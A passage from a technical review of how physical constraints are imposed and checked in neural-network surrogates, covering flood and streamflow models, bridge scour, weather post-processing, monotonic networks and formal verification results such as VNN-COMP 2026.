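| None | 2,640 m³ | 46.9 m³/s |
| Whole catchment | 2,794 m³ | 48.1 m³/s |
| Each node | 2,116 m³ | 26.1 m³/s |
| Both | 2,216 m³ | 25.9 m³/s |

The penalty at each node nearly halved the flow error. It ties the predicted volume at a node to the predicted flows on its links, so training on one helps to correct the other. The catchment penalty uses only known flows across the outer boundary, so it does not tie predicted volumes to predicted flows. The differences in volume error are less certain because they are at most about as large as the spread between test groups. The comparison gives no figures for how closely the predictions satisfied either balance.

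### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed network applies the penalty to a governing equation. In its basic form, the network takes a place and a time as inputs and returns the depth and velocity of the water there. Because the network is a formula, a program can calculate exactly how its outputs change in space and time. In a straight channel of constant width without rain, conservation of volume requires

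∂h/∂t + ∂(hu)/∂x = 0,

where h is depth, u is velocity, t is time and x is distance along the channel. The first term is the rate at which depth rises, and the second is the rate at which the flow carries water away. If the network's outputs make the left side 0.01 instead of 0, the residual r is 0.01.

The program calculates residuals at many sample points, also called collocation points, and training minimises a physics-informed loss such as

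L = λₑ mean(r²) + λ_b mean(e_b²) + λ₀ mean(e₀²) + λ_d mean(e_d²).

Here e_b is the error at the boundaries, such as a wrong inflow, e₀ is the error in the starting state, and e_d is the error against measurements. A second equation, for momentum, adds its own residual. The sample points need no measurements, and some networks train without e_d.

The four terms can differ greatly in size, so engineers have to balance their weights. *Integrating Newton's Laws with deep learning for enhanced physics-informed compound flood modelling* (2025) describes an extensive search for weights that keep any one term from dominating. It also replaces the volume residual at each point with a penalty on the total volume, which avoids some of the training difficulty that pointwise residuals cause.

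A small average residual does not guarantee a valid depth everywhere. Suppose the ground in the car park is at 12.03 m and the network predicts still water with a level surface at 12.00 m, which gives a depth of −0.03 m. The volume residual is zero because nothing moves or changes. The momentum residual is also zero because the equation balances for any level, motionless surface, whether it is above or below the ground. Only the other terms of the loss, or a separate bound, can rule out this impossible depth.

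The average can also hide a local failure. If 9,999 sample points have a residual of zero and one has a residual of 0.1, the mean squared residual is one millionth.

Some physics-informed networks for shallow water use a separate measure to keep the predicted depth from going negative. *Well-Balanced WE-PINNs for the Shallow Water Equations over Smooth and Discontinuous Bathymetries* (2026) uses a barrier against depths close to zero, with a safety threshold of 0.05 m. The predicted depth in its test cases never fell below 0.42 m, so the barrier never acted. The volume balance held to within 0.03% of the initial volume, but the tests do not show how the method handles dry ground.

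### When almost still water passes the test

Liu (2026), in *Finite Volume-Informed Neural Network Framework for 2D Shallow Water Equations*, found that the physics terms can lead training to the wrong flow. Liu applies the equations over whole cells instead of at points, so the change in each cell has to match what crosses its edges, plus effects such as friction. This finite-volume form still works at sudden jumps in the water surface, where slopes do not exist. A softplus function keeps the depth positive, so positivity does not depend on the physics loss.

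The main test is a channel 15 m long and 5 m wide with a block in the flow. The water starts at rest, 0.4 m deep, and more water enters at one end at 0.38 m³/s. Liu measured the errors after 360 seconds by comparison with SRH-2D, a conventional simulation program.

| Training | Velocity error | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Physics only | 0.166 m/s | 0.0025 m |
| Physics and 50 velocity measurements | 0.022 m/s | 0.0042 m |
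| Physics and 200 velocity measurements | 0.0077 m/s | 0.0045 m |
| 200 velocity measurements, no physics | 0.0100 m/s | 0.0015 m |

The "measurements" are values from random points in the simulation. With physics alone, the network predicted almost still water everywhere except near the inlet. Water enters at an average of about 0.19 m/s, so a velocity error of 0.166 m/s means the network missed most of the flow. Its depth error was still smaller than with 50 or 200 measurements, so anyone who compared only the depth errors would have preferred it.

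Still water satisfies the balance in almost every cell, since nothing enters, leaves or changes. It violates the equations only near the inlet, which contributes little to an average over roughly 100,000 combinations of cell and time. To measure the effect, Liu took the network trained with 200 measurements and set its predicted momentum to zero. This made the physics loss 7 times as large and the data loss 310 times as large. The physics loss is therefore lower for the right flow than for still water, but the difference is too small to move training away from still water.

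With 200 measurements, adding the physics loss reduced the velocity error by 23% but tripled the depth error. Liu lists one result per setting, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of these changes. When the training data covered every cell at several times, the physics loss made almost no difference.

The physics loss alone can be enough in a simpler case. Liu's network reproduced a one-dimensional dam break, with water 2.0 m deep on one side and 0.5 m on the other, to a typical depth error of 0.06 m. It failed on a real one-kilometre stretch of the Savannah River, where its velocity error was 0.60 m/s. Adding five complete snapshots from SRH-2D to the training data cut this error to 0.032 m/s, but training on the snapshots without the physics loss worked equally well.

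Using two hundred velocities from the end of the Savannah simulation reduced the final velocity error to 0.072 m/s, but 12 minutes into the hour-long simulation, the predicted depths were typically wrong by 1.8 m. None of the tests included a flood spreading over large areas of dry land.

### A scour formula in the loss

The physics in a loss can also be a rough engineering formula. Yousefpour and Wang (2024), in *Physics-Inspired Deep Learning and Transferable Models for Bridge Scour Prediction*, used the US highway administration's HEC-18 formula for scour at a bridge pier:

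scour depth = 2.0 a K₁K₂K₃ (y₁/a)^0.35 Fr^0.43,

where a is the width of the pier, y₁ is the water depth upstream, Fr is the Froude number, and the K's correct for the pier's shape, the direction of the flow and the riverbed. Most of the data behind the formula came from laboratories. Their networks read a week of hourly measurements at one of four bridges in Alaska and forecast the riverbed for the next week.

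The loss adds the formula's error to the network's error, and training adjusts correction factors in the formula along with the network's weights. The fitted value of one factor, which multiplies the whole formula, ranged from 0.37 at one bridge to 2.48 at another. In a second version of the formula, the hole deepens gradually towards its maximum.

The published equations do not show clearly how the formula improves the network. If both errors are measured against the observed depths, training on the formula's error adjusts only the formula's own factors, not the network's weights. The paper's list of symbols describes the value both errors are measured against as a prediction, which would allow a link between the formula and the network, but the text does not explain one.

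The second version gave mixed results. At the Knik River bridge, it cut the mean squared error of an LSTM from 0.478 to 0.236 m² and that of a convolutional network from 0.283 to 0.236 m². At the Chilkat River bridge, the LSTM's error fell by 70%, but the convolutional network's rose from 0.214 to 0.233 m². The second version also measures scour from the bed level at the start of each stretch of data, which may explain some of the improvement.

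The method does not guarantee a valid scour depth, because the LSTM's last layer is linear and its forecasts are unbounded. A lower bound of zero would be wrong, since sediment can refill the hole and raise the bed above the reference level, where scour depth is negative by convention. The formula cannot describe refilling, so Yousefpour and Wang switch off its part of the loss while refilling occurs.

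### Penalties compared with built-in constraints

*Physics-constrained deep learning postprocessing of temperature and humidity* (Zanetta, Nerini and colleagues, 2022) tested both approaches on weather forecasts for 131 Swiss stations. The networks correct air temperature, dew point (the temperature at which the air would become saturated), pressure, relative humidity and the amount of water vapour per kilogram of dry air. Two formulas give the last two from the first three.

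The penalised network minimises

(1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × penalty,

where the penalty measures how far the last two predictions depart from the formulas. Another network has the formulas built in and predicts only the first three quantities directly. A third uses the formulas only after training.

| Version | Temperature error | Relative humidity error |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.355 °C | 8.74 percentage points |
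| Penalty, α = 0.995 | 1.343 °C | 8.72 percentage points |
| Formulas built in | 1.340 °C | 8.68 percentage points |
| Formulas applied after training | 1.356 °C | 8.91 percentage points |

The penalty reduced accuracy little or not at all up to α = 0.995, where it has 199 times the weight of the ordinary loss. Errors began to grow above that value. This threshold would not apply to another problem, because it depends on the scale of the two terms. Zanetta and colleagues also found that the effect of α depends strongly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, so engineers have to tune α and the learning rate together.

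The penalised network still predicted some relative humidities above 100%, because the penalty applies only when its predictions are inconsistent with each other. For example, at an air temperature of 20 °C and a dew point of 21 °C, the formula gives a relative humidity of 106%, so a network that predicts all three values incurs no penalty. The built-in version prevents this by predicting how far the dew point lies below the air temperature and passing that difference through a ReLU.

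Building in the formulas reduced errors for all five quantities by up to about 3% compared with applying them after training, but in the aerosol experiment, including the constraints in training brought no benefit. With only 1% of the training data, the built-in version lost slightly less accuracy than the others. None of the constraints helped when Zanetta and colleagues trained the networks without summer data and tested them on summer heat.

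More recently, Lan and colleagues compared a penalty on drift in the total with FluxNet, which conserves the total by design. On the ring road, the penalty reduced drift by about a third for the ResNet and two thirds for the FNO, but raised their average errors by 9% and 15%. FluxNet almost eliminated drift, and its errors were less than half those of the unpenalised networks.

On shallow water, the same penalty made the ResNet more accurate and the FNO less accurate. It also made the ResNet's negative depths ten times smaller on average, but the FNO's three times larger. The penalty acts on the total, not the sign, so these results do not show how well a penalty on negative depths would have worked.

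Small violations can matter more when surrogates are used in sequence. Iftakher and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant, where each unit's output feeds the next and small errors in a balance can build up along the chain.

### Learning how strictly to apply a balance

An engineer can also let training decide how strictly a balance should hold. Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona (2026), in *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference*, predict a mean and a variance for each output, then shift the means towards the balance. For three cells that each have variance σ², the share of the excess water removed is

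3σ² / (3σ² + r),

where r is the tolerance. With r = 0 the balance holds exactly, and with r = 3σ² the shift removes half the excess. Unlike a penalty, the shift also applies to every new prediction.

Marsh and colleagues tested the shift on a simulated lithium-ion battery with a voltage balance and a heat balance. The median violation was more than 100 times smaller for voltage and more than 10,000 times smaller for heat than in a similar network without the shift, and accuracy was comparable.

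The learned tolerance was about 0.00001 for voltage but 0.14 for heat. Marsh and colleagues attribute the difference to measurement noise. However, the distribution learned for the heat tolerance is almost identical to the one they assumed before training. On a logarithmic scale, the mean moved only from −2 to −1.99 and the standard deviation stayed at 1, so training provided almost no information about how strictly the heat balance should hold.

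## What if the value is possible but the trend is not?

A network can keep every prediction within its bounds and still respond to its inputs in a way that physics rules out. An LSTM trained on daily river flows in 15 Californian watersheds did this. Its last layer has a ReLU, so it cannot predict a negative flow. In ten test years, it was more accurate on average than three conventional models that simulate snow, soil and evaporation. Researchers then raised the temperature inputs by 1 to 4 °C and left precipitation unchanged. Warmer air evaporates more water, so the runoff ratio,

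R = total streamflow / total precipitation,

should fall. All three conventional models predicted a fall in all 15 watersheds, but the LSTM predicted a rise in six.

When an output must rise or fall as an input changes, an error in the trend shows only when two predictions are compared. For example, if two years each have 1,000 mm of rain and snow, 400 mm and 420 mm of streamflow are both possible, but the warmer year should not have the higher streamflow.

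### Streamflow in a warmer climate

The training data contain no record of the same watershed getting the same rain at temperatures 4 °C higher, so they provide little information about what should happen in that case. Training on a wider range of watersheds helps. When the researchers repeated the test with an LSTM trained on 531 watersheds across the United States, the runoff ratio fell steadily in all but 27. Seventeen of those 27 contain some permanent snow or ice, which can melt and raise the flow for some years, so part of the predicted increase may be real.

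Adding physical information to the Californian network gave mixed results. With evaporation from one conventional model as an extra input, the ratio no longer rose in any watershed, but with evaporation from either of the other two models, it rose in more watersheds than before.

Models can also respond wrongly over a period of days. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* examines LSTMs in 672 North American catchments where they predict flow well. In over 70% of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a short rise in temperature increased the predicted flow, even without rainfall.

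These experiments change the inputs artificially, but Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, used warming that has already happened. They trained models on data from 918 catchments in Central Europe from 1960 to 1990, then tested them on 2000 to 2023. Observed mean flows fell by 4.6 to 9.4% between the periods, while the LSTM's fell by 8.5 to 12.6%, which was the right direction but too strong a response. A hybrid model, in which a network sets the parameters of a conventional water-balance model, matched the observed changes well. The LSTM was still the most accurate model in both periods, so comparing accuracy alone would have favored the model with the worse trend.

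### A ceiling on predicted floods

An LSTM with a linear last layer has a highest possible prediction, which anyone with its weights can calculate. Each memory unit passes on

h = o × tanh(c),

where c is the content of the memory and o, the output gate, is a sigmoid between 0 and 1. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, so h also lies between −1 and 1. The linear last layer multiplies each h by its weight w, then adds up the results and a constant b. No term wᵢhᵢ can exceed the size of its weight, |wᵢ|. As Kratzert (2024), in *HESS Opinions*, shows, the prediction therefore stays below

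b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|.

Suppose a network has three units with weights of 1.5, −0.8 and 0.7, and b is 0.2. Its upper limit is 3.2 in standardised units. If the flows have a mean of 3 mm a day and a standard deviation of 5, that converts to 3 + 5 × 3.2 = 19 mm a day. (Hydrologists often divide flow by the catchment's area, which gives a depth they can compare with rain.) The same reasoning gives a lower limit of −11 mm a day. The upper limit could exclude real floods, and the lower one allows negative flows.

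In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) calculated the highest flow that LSTMs with 64 memory units could predict after training on 196 Swiss catchments. This limit averaged 73 mm a day. The training data include 66 days with higher flows, up to 183 mm, so the networks could not reproduce some of the floods they had been trained on. Those days make up about 0.01% of the data. Baste and colleagues suggest that fitting them might have reduced accuracy on ordinary days, but they could not determine the cause from their experiments.

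They then tested the networks with design storms, the rainfall totals that engineers use to size drains and dams. They chose 201 very wet days in 25 catchments and replaced the recorded rain with the amounts expected once in 50, 100 and 300 years on average. They also tested a hybrid model on the same storms. The table shows the increase from the 50-year to the 300-year storm when all the rain falls in one day.

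| Events | Rain | LSTM's peak flow | Hybrid's peak flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three catchments with the highest flows | +39% | +6% | +51% |
| Highest-flow event in each of the 25 catchments | +43% | +25% | +48% |

In the three catchments, the LSTM's predicted flow per millimetre of rain fell by about a quarter. Hydrologists usually expect it to rise in a larger storm, because more of the ground is saturated and cannot absorb further rain.

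The highest flow the LSTM predicted was 60 mm a day, for a storm of 304 mm. Even 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days did not produce a higher prediction. The prediction could reach the ceiling of 73 mm only if every unit were at its limit at the same time, with the sign that matches its weight.

The way the memory updates also limits the effect of a sudden storm. Each day,

new c = f × old c + i × g,

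where the forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and g, calculated from the weather and the previous day's outputs, lies between −1 and 1. The term i × g can therefore add less than 1 to a memory in one day, however hard it rains. If the memory starts at zero, h stays below tanh(1), or 0.76. Baste and colleagues found that in most one-day storms, the input gate kept the extra rain out of the memory or the forget gate discarded most of what it held.

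Larger networks and more data raise both limits but do not remove them, as these figures from Baste and colleagues show (all in mm a day):

| Memory units | Training catchments | Largest flow in training | Ceiling | Highest flow in design storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Swiss | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256 | Swiss | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| 64 | Swiss and US | 299 | 115 | 84 |
| 256 | Swiss and US | 299 | 193 | 110 |

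If an LSTM's weights were random, adding units would automatically raise its maximum prediction, but Klotz, Baste and colleagues (2025) caution in *The relationship between theoretical maximum prediction limits of the LSTM* that the relationship is more complicated once training has adjusted the weights.

Ordinary test scores did not reveal the problem. Hydrologists usually report the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow. The Swiss LSTMs had a median of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for the hybrid. The design storms were also limited, because Baste and colleagues changed the rain but not the temperature or sunshine. The hybrid's flood predictions may still be wrong even though their trend is plausible. The highest was 144 mm a day, which is below the largest flow in its training data.

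Tests on real floods gave similar results. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) compared a hybrid with an hourly LSTM in US catchments. For floods expected less than once in 100 years, the typical error in peak flow was 59.4% for the LSTM and about 39% for the hybrid, a reduction of 34%. Over all hours, the LSTM scored slightly higher, with an efficiency of 0.726 against 0.710. The two models used different weather records, which may explain part of the gap.

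### Conserving water is not enough

A model can conserve mass and still get the direction or size of a response wrong. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 32 water models on invented catchments, where they could change one condition and hold the rest fixed. One model was a mass-conserving network, saved at five stages of training, and its water balance closed to within 0.001% of precipitation at every stage. Li and colleagues then applied the same 60 mm storm to a wet catchment and a dry one. The wet catchment should produce more runoff, and their rule required a difference of at least 1.2 mm. Three of the five saved versions gave only 0.1 to 0.4 mm more, and another gave 2.3 mm less.

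Another test used the published weights of an LSTM from the model family used in a global flood-forecasting system. Enlarging the biggest storm up to tenfold added 526 mm of rain, but the LSTM turned only 35 mm of it into runoff, even though the soil could hold no more than 320 mm. An exact model of the catchment turned 56 to 100% of the added rain into runoff. With 3 °C of warming, the LSTM's predicted runoff fell, as it should, but by too little in three of five runs.

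The invented catchment may be unlike any in the LSTM's training data, and Li and colleagues had to estimate some of its inputs. The results therefore describe the LSTM under those conditions, not the working forecast system. Conventional models did about as well as the AI-based ones, passing 76% of their tests compared with 74%.

### Networks that can only rise

A monotonic network guarantees the direction of a response through its weights. Take a network with two units that predicts the depth d in one cell from the river level x:

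d = c + v₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + v₂σ(w₂x + b₂),

where σ is the activation. The slope of the prediction is

v₁w₁σ′(w₁x + b₁) + v₂w₂σ′(w₂x + b₂).

If σ never decreases, its slope σ′ is never negative. If the v's and w's are also zero or more, every factor is non-negative, so d cannot fall as x rises. The same is true for any number of layers. A program can keep the weights non-negative during training by setting each one to the square or absolute value of a freely adjustable number. If the response must fall as x rises, the program reverses the sign of the input.

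Now let both units be ReLUs with corners at river levels of 1 and 2 m, so that

d = v₁ max(0, x − 1) + v₂ max(0, x − 2).

| River level | v₁ = 0.5, v₂ = −0.7 | v₁ = 0.2, v₂ = 0.5 | v₁ = 0.5, v₂ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 2 m | 0.5 m | 0.2 m | 0.5 m |
| 3 m | 0.3 m | 0.9 m | 0.6 m |

With v₂ = −0.7, the depth falls from 0.5 to 0.3 m as the river rises, which is the error the constraint should prevent. With two positive weights, the depth can only rise. But banning negative weights also excludes v₂ = −0.4, which gives a valid curve that never falls. The depth rises quickly and then levels off, as it might where water spills over a road and drains away. If the corners stay where they are, the best permitted fit to its depths of 0, 0.5 and 0.6 m is a straight rise from the first corner, which gives 0, 0.34 and 0.68 m.

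*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains the restriction. A ReLU's slope never decreases, and adding or nesting such functions with non-negative weights preserves this property. The network can therefore represent curves that steepen but none that level off. Sigmoid units can level off, but each returns at most 1, so the prediction can never exceed c + v₁ + v₂. The LSTM has the same kind of ceiling, but here it is a side effect of a physical constraint.

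Newer designs avoid both problems by adding a reflected ReLU, min(0, z), which rises up to zero and then stays flat. With it, non-negative weights can reproduce the curve that levels off:

d = 0.4 max(0, 1 + min(0, x − 2)) + 0.1 max(0, x − 1).

At 2 m this gives 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 m, and at 3 m, 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 m. Above 3 m it keeps rising without limit. Sartor and colleagues prove that a four-layer network can match any rising function at any finite set of points if its layers alternate between activations that flatten on the left and activations that flatten on the right. Ordinary ReLUs can do the same if all the weights are zero or negative, because each layer then reverses the direction of the response, and an even number of reversals restores it.

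*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) describes another design, which limits the slope of an ordinary network and adds a straight line to its output. If the slope of the network's output g(x) is always between −1 and 1, then the slope of g(x) + x is between 0 and 2, so the sum cannot decrease as x increases.

Control over the slope is useful because requiring only the right direction is a weak constraint. The Swiss LSTM's flows rose from the 50-year to the 300-year storm in the three highest-flow catchments, so they would have satisfied a rule that flow must not fall as rain increases. An engineer predicting a storm's total runoff from its total rain could limit the slope of g to between −0.45 and 0.45 and add 0.55 times the rain. Every extra millimetre of rain would then produce between 0.1 and 1 mm of runoff, which rules out both a flat response and runoff that increases faster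 than rain.

A penalty on slopes in the wrong direction is easier to add to an existing network but, like other penalties, does not guarantee correct behavior for new inputs. Sartor and colleagues note that formally proving that such a network never violates the required trend can take a great deal of computation.

### When the required direction is false

Forcing a network's output to always move in one direction as an input rises does harm if the real response sometimes goes the other way. Over many years, warming reduces the share of precipitation that reaches a river, but a warm spring day melts snow and raises the flow. A network that could never predict more flow on a warmer day would miss the spring flood. The assumption that warming reduces flow may also not hold for the yearly total in a catchment with glaciers. An engineer therefore has to state which output must fall, over what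 period, and which other inputs stay fixed.

Even at a bridge pier, where faster water should dig a deeper scour hole, laboratory experiments with uniform sand show a dip in depth as velocity increases. While the riverbed upstream is still, the final depth of the hole increases with velocity and peaks at about the speed where the whole bed begins to move. Above that speed, sand arriving from upstream partly refills the hole, so its average depth falls somewhat before rising towards a second peak. The HEC-18 formula does not include this dip. At a fixed water depth, it always predicts deeper scour for a higher velocity.

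Suppose the true depths at four increasing velocities are 1.2, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.9 m, so the depth dips by 10% after the first peak. The non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared error gives 1.2, 1.9, 1.9 and 1.9 m. It underestimates the depth at the first peak by 0.1 m, which is the dangerous direction for a foundation. More measurements of the same kind would not remove this error, because it comes from requiring that the curve never fall.

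A curve that never falls can still serve as a safety limit. The values 1.2, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.0 m are never too shallow, although they overstate the scour at the two highest velocities. For a best estimate, an engineer could require the scour depth to rise with velocity only until the bed starts to move, so that the network can fit the dip at higher velocities. The velocity at which the bed starts to move depends on the sand grain size and the water depth, so the network needs both as inputs.

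## How can a network be checked before and during use?

Few networks guarantee every physical constraint that matters. A ReLU on the last layer prevents negative depths, but the network can still violate a conservation law or predict smaller depths when the river rises. Engineers therefore have to check for such violations on test data before the network is used, and in its forecasts during use.

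### What a test without violations shows

Suppose a network makes no impossible predictions in n independent test cases. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where the 3 comes from −ln 0.05 = 2.996. An engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. A clean test of 1,000 cases puts the limit at 0.3%, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. A single violation raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

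The 3/n rule requires independent cases, but neighbouring cells in a flood map are not independent. The Forlì test set has 38 events, each with 659 polygons and 216 passes, which gives 5.4 million predicted depths. If an uncorrected network produced no negative depths on this set, applying the rule to every prediction would give a rate below one in 1.8 million. But one badly handled storm can produce thousands of negative depths at once, so it is safer to set n to 38, the number of events. The test would then show only that fewer than about 8% of similar events would contain a negative depth.

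The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose 1% of test storms are heavier than any in the training data, and the network predicts a negative depth in a fifth of those storms but in no others. Its violation rate is 0.2%, so it has a 37% chance of producing no violations in a test of 500 storms. If it produces none, the engineer would correctly conclude that the rate is below 0.6%. But if 30% of the storms in a later, wetter year are that heavy, the rate rises to 6%, ten times the limit.

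Retraining can also invalidate the limit. If an engineer adjusts the network until a test set shows no violations, those cases have influenced the design, so the 3/n calculation is valid only with a new test set.

### Testing where violations are likely

A random test set may contain few of the cases most likely to fail, so engineers should also construct some deliberately. For a flood network, these could include:

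| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| No rain or inflow, and every cell dry | Depth stays at zero throughout the rollout |
| A closed area with 1 cm of water in one cell | No negative depths, and no change in total volume |
| Zero flow in the river, with rain on the town | No negative depths, and no more water than the rain supplied |
| Twice the heaviest rain in the training data | No negative depths, and no more extra water than extra rain |
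| Two runs that differ only in river level | No lower depth beside the river in the run with the higher level |

The same approach works for a stationary vehicle or a turbine at full power, where the true value is also at a limit. In slides on Collins Aerospace's work with Europe's aviation regulator, Cofer (2023) compares inputs near the edge of a system's intended operating conditions to the abnormal inputs used in tests under DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software.

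Tests chosen for their difficulty do not show how often a network will make physically impossible predictions in ordinary use. If a network fails 3 of 20 such tests, its failure rate in ordinary use could be far below 15%.

A program can also search for violations. It tries many inputs spread across the allowed range, then adjusts the ones with the lowest predictions to push those predictions lower. Any negative depth it finds gives the engineer an example to study, but if it finds none, there may still be one between the inputs it tried.

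### Proving a statement for every input

Formal verification can rule out violations between the tested inputs. A verification program, or verifier, takes a network, a range of inputs and a statement about the output, and tries to prove that the statement holds for every input in the range. Take a small network that predicts a depth y from a scaled river level x between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x + 0.2) − 0.8 · ReLU(x).

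The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value of each part. The first term lies between 0.2 and 1.2, and the second subtracts between 0 and 0.8. The bounds on y are therefore

0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

These bounds are correct but far too wide. The lower bound combines the first term at x = 0 with the second at x = 1, although x cannot have both values at once. Since x is never negative here, both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, so y = 0.2 + 0.2x, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.4.

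Splitting the range of x into four equal parts reduces the mismatch.

| Range of x | First term | Amount subtracted | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.55 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.95 to 1.20 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.15 to 0.60 |

No lower bound is negative, so y is never negative for x from 0 to 1. Two parts would not have been enough, because the lower bound for the first half is −0.2.

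A verifier can prove a statement, refute it or leave it undecided. Refuting the claim that y is never negative requires an input that produces a negative value, so the original lower bound of −0.6 alone leaves the claim undecided.

Splitting every input soon becomes impractical, since dividing each of 12 inputs into four parts gives almost 17 million combinations. Many verifiers instead split on the ReLUs, treating each uncertain one first as on and then as off. They also track how each unit depends on the inputs when computing bounds, which avoids much of the mismatch in the example.

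By comparing two copies of a network, a verifier can check whether the output moves in the required direction when an input changes. If the output f must not fall as the river level x rises, the verifier tries to prove that f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′ ≥ x and the other inputs are equal. A network designed to be monotonic in certain inputs does not need this check for those inputs.

### The Collins Aerospace benchmark

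Verifiers can now handle some networks of practical size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three networks from Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment. The networks predict the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings taken during flight. They have 400 to 800 inputs and about 60,000 to 262,000 weights.

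The benchmark contains 62 cases, each pairing a network with a statement of one of these kinds:

- **Output range:** if the inputs stay within given ranges, the predicted life stays within an expected range.
- **Monotonicity:** the prediction responds in the required direction when inputs shift by 5 to 20% from a test case.
- **Robustness:** the prediction stays close to its original value when 2 to 16 inputs change by 5 to 40%.

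The table gives the results for the ten tools listed. The times exclude start-up.

| Tool | Statements proved | Statements refuted | Longest time for one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT | 45 each | 17 each | Between 1 and 1.5 s |
| n2v, nnenum | 45 each | 17 each | 2 to 2.5 s |
| NeuralSAT, NNV | 45 each | 17 each | 11 to 13 s |
| CORA | 45 | 0 | 20 s |
| SobolBox | 1, without a valid proof | 17 | 994 s |
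| Agate | 0 | 0 | No valid results |

Seven tools settled every case. SobolBox, which searches for violations as described above, found all 17 violations in less than 6 seconds each. It took 994 seconds to report the one remaining statement as true, though its method could not prove that statement.

Each of the 17 refutations shows that at least one input in a chosen range breaks the statement. That input may be rare in practice, so the refutations do not mean that 27% of the networks' predictions are impossible. Ladner and colleagues also do not say how many of the 17 concern monotonicity or output range, and a network can fail a robustness check without breaking any physical constraint. The proofs are limited too, since many cover only a small region around one test case.

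Another benchmark in the competition tests physical constraints more directly. Its networks predict how a power grid should meet demand, and each statement to be proved sets a tolerance for how far a prediction may break the power balance or the limits on lines, generators and voltages. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 statements and refuted 6. The tolerances were chosen partly so that a simple search would not find a counterexample, so they may be looser than a grid operator would accept.

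Verifying a flood map would be harder. With 12 inputs for each of 659 polygons, one pass of the Forlì network has 7,908 inputs, and a 72-hour forecast repeats the pass 216 times. A proof that one pass never produces a negative depth would cover the whole forecast only if every pass also kept its depths within the input range that the proof covers.

### Mistakes in the proof

A verifier can itself be wrong. In the competition's main track of 3,373 cases, NeuralSAT gave 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and nnenum gave 58, although both were right on every Collins case. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such result. Vibecheck came second and gave none. Its developers wrote it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that others can check. Until then, an engineer can repeat an important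 proof with a second tool.

Rounding also matters when a prediction is very close to a limit. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the network runs on rounded numbers. The first row of the worked example has a lower bound of exactly zero, so even a tiny rounding error could make it negative. Splitting x into eight parts raises the lowest bound to 0.1, which leaves a margin for rounding error.

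The 2026 competition ran each proposed counterexample through the same software. If the output violated the statement only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but that counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. For a depth in metres, that tolerance is a tenth of a millimetre.

### Resetting a negative bound to zero

Verification can lose information if someone corrects the output bounds before judging them. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, verified one network that estimates a battery's state of charge and another that predicts the remaining life of a jet engine. They added bounded noise to the sensor readings and calculated a range that contains every possible output, though it may be wider than necessary. They replaced any negative lower bound with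 zero, because a negative charge has no physical meaning.

A negative lower bound can mean that the method's bounds are too wide, as in the worked example, or that the network can predict a negative value. The reset hides the violation, so users can't see that they need to find out which explanation is right.

Resetting negative values to zero can also turn a failure into a pass. For the engine, the whole calculated range must lie within 10 cycles of the true remaining life. If the true remaining life is 6 cycles, the allowed range is −4 to 16. A calculated range of −30 to 12 fails, but the reset changes it to 0 to 12, which passes. A second score, the share of the calculated range that overlaps the allowed one, rises from 38% to 100%. The reset can turn a failure into a pass only when the engine is close to failure, which is when a wrong prediction matters most.

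Resetting a bound to zero is reasonable if the program in use also clips its output to zero, because the result then describes the finished program. Reporting the original bounds separately would still show how much the result depends on clipping. Pal and colleagues do not say how often they reset a bound, so the effect on their scores is unknown.

The battery results show that a small increase in input noise can change the result of such a check from pass to fail. The training data came from driving at 25 °C and the test data from −10 °C. With 1% noise in all five inputs, the calculated range stayed within 5% of the true charge at all 100 time steps, but with 2.5% noise it did so at none of them. The calculation took an average of 0.7 seconds with noise in one reading, and 92 seconds with 5% noise in every input at all 30 steps of the input series.

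For the engine, Pal and colleagues also wanted to show that the predicted life falls over time. They fitted a straight line to the bounds and treated its downward slope as a guarantee. But a line fitted to predictions of 50, 40, 45 and 30 cycles also slopes downward, even though the predicted life rises from 40 to 45. Comparing each value with the previous one would catch the rise.

### EASA's position

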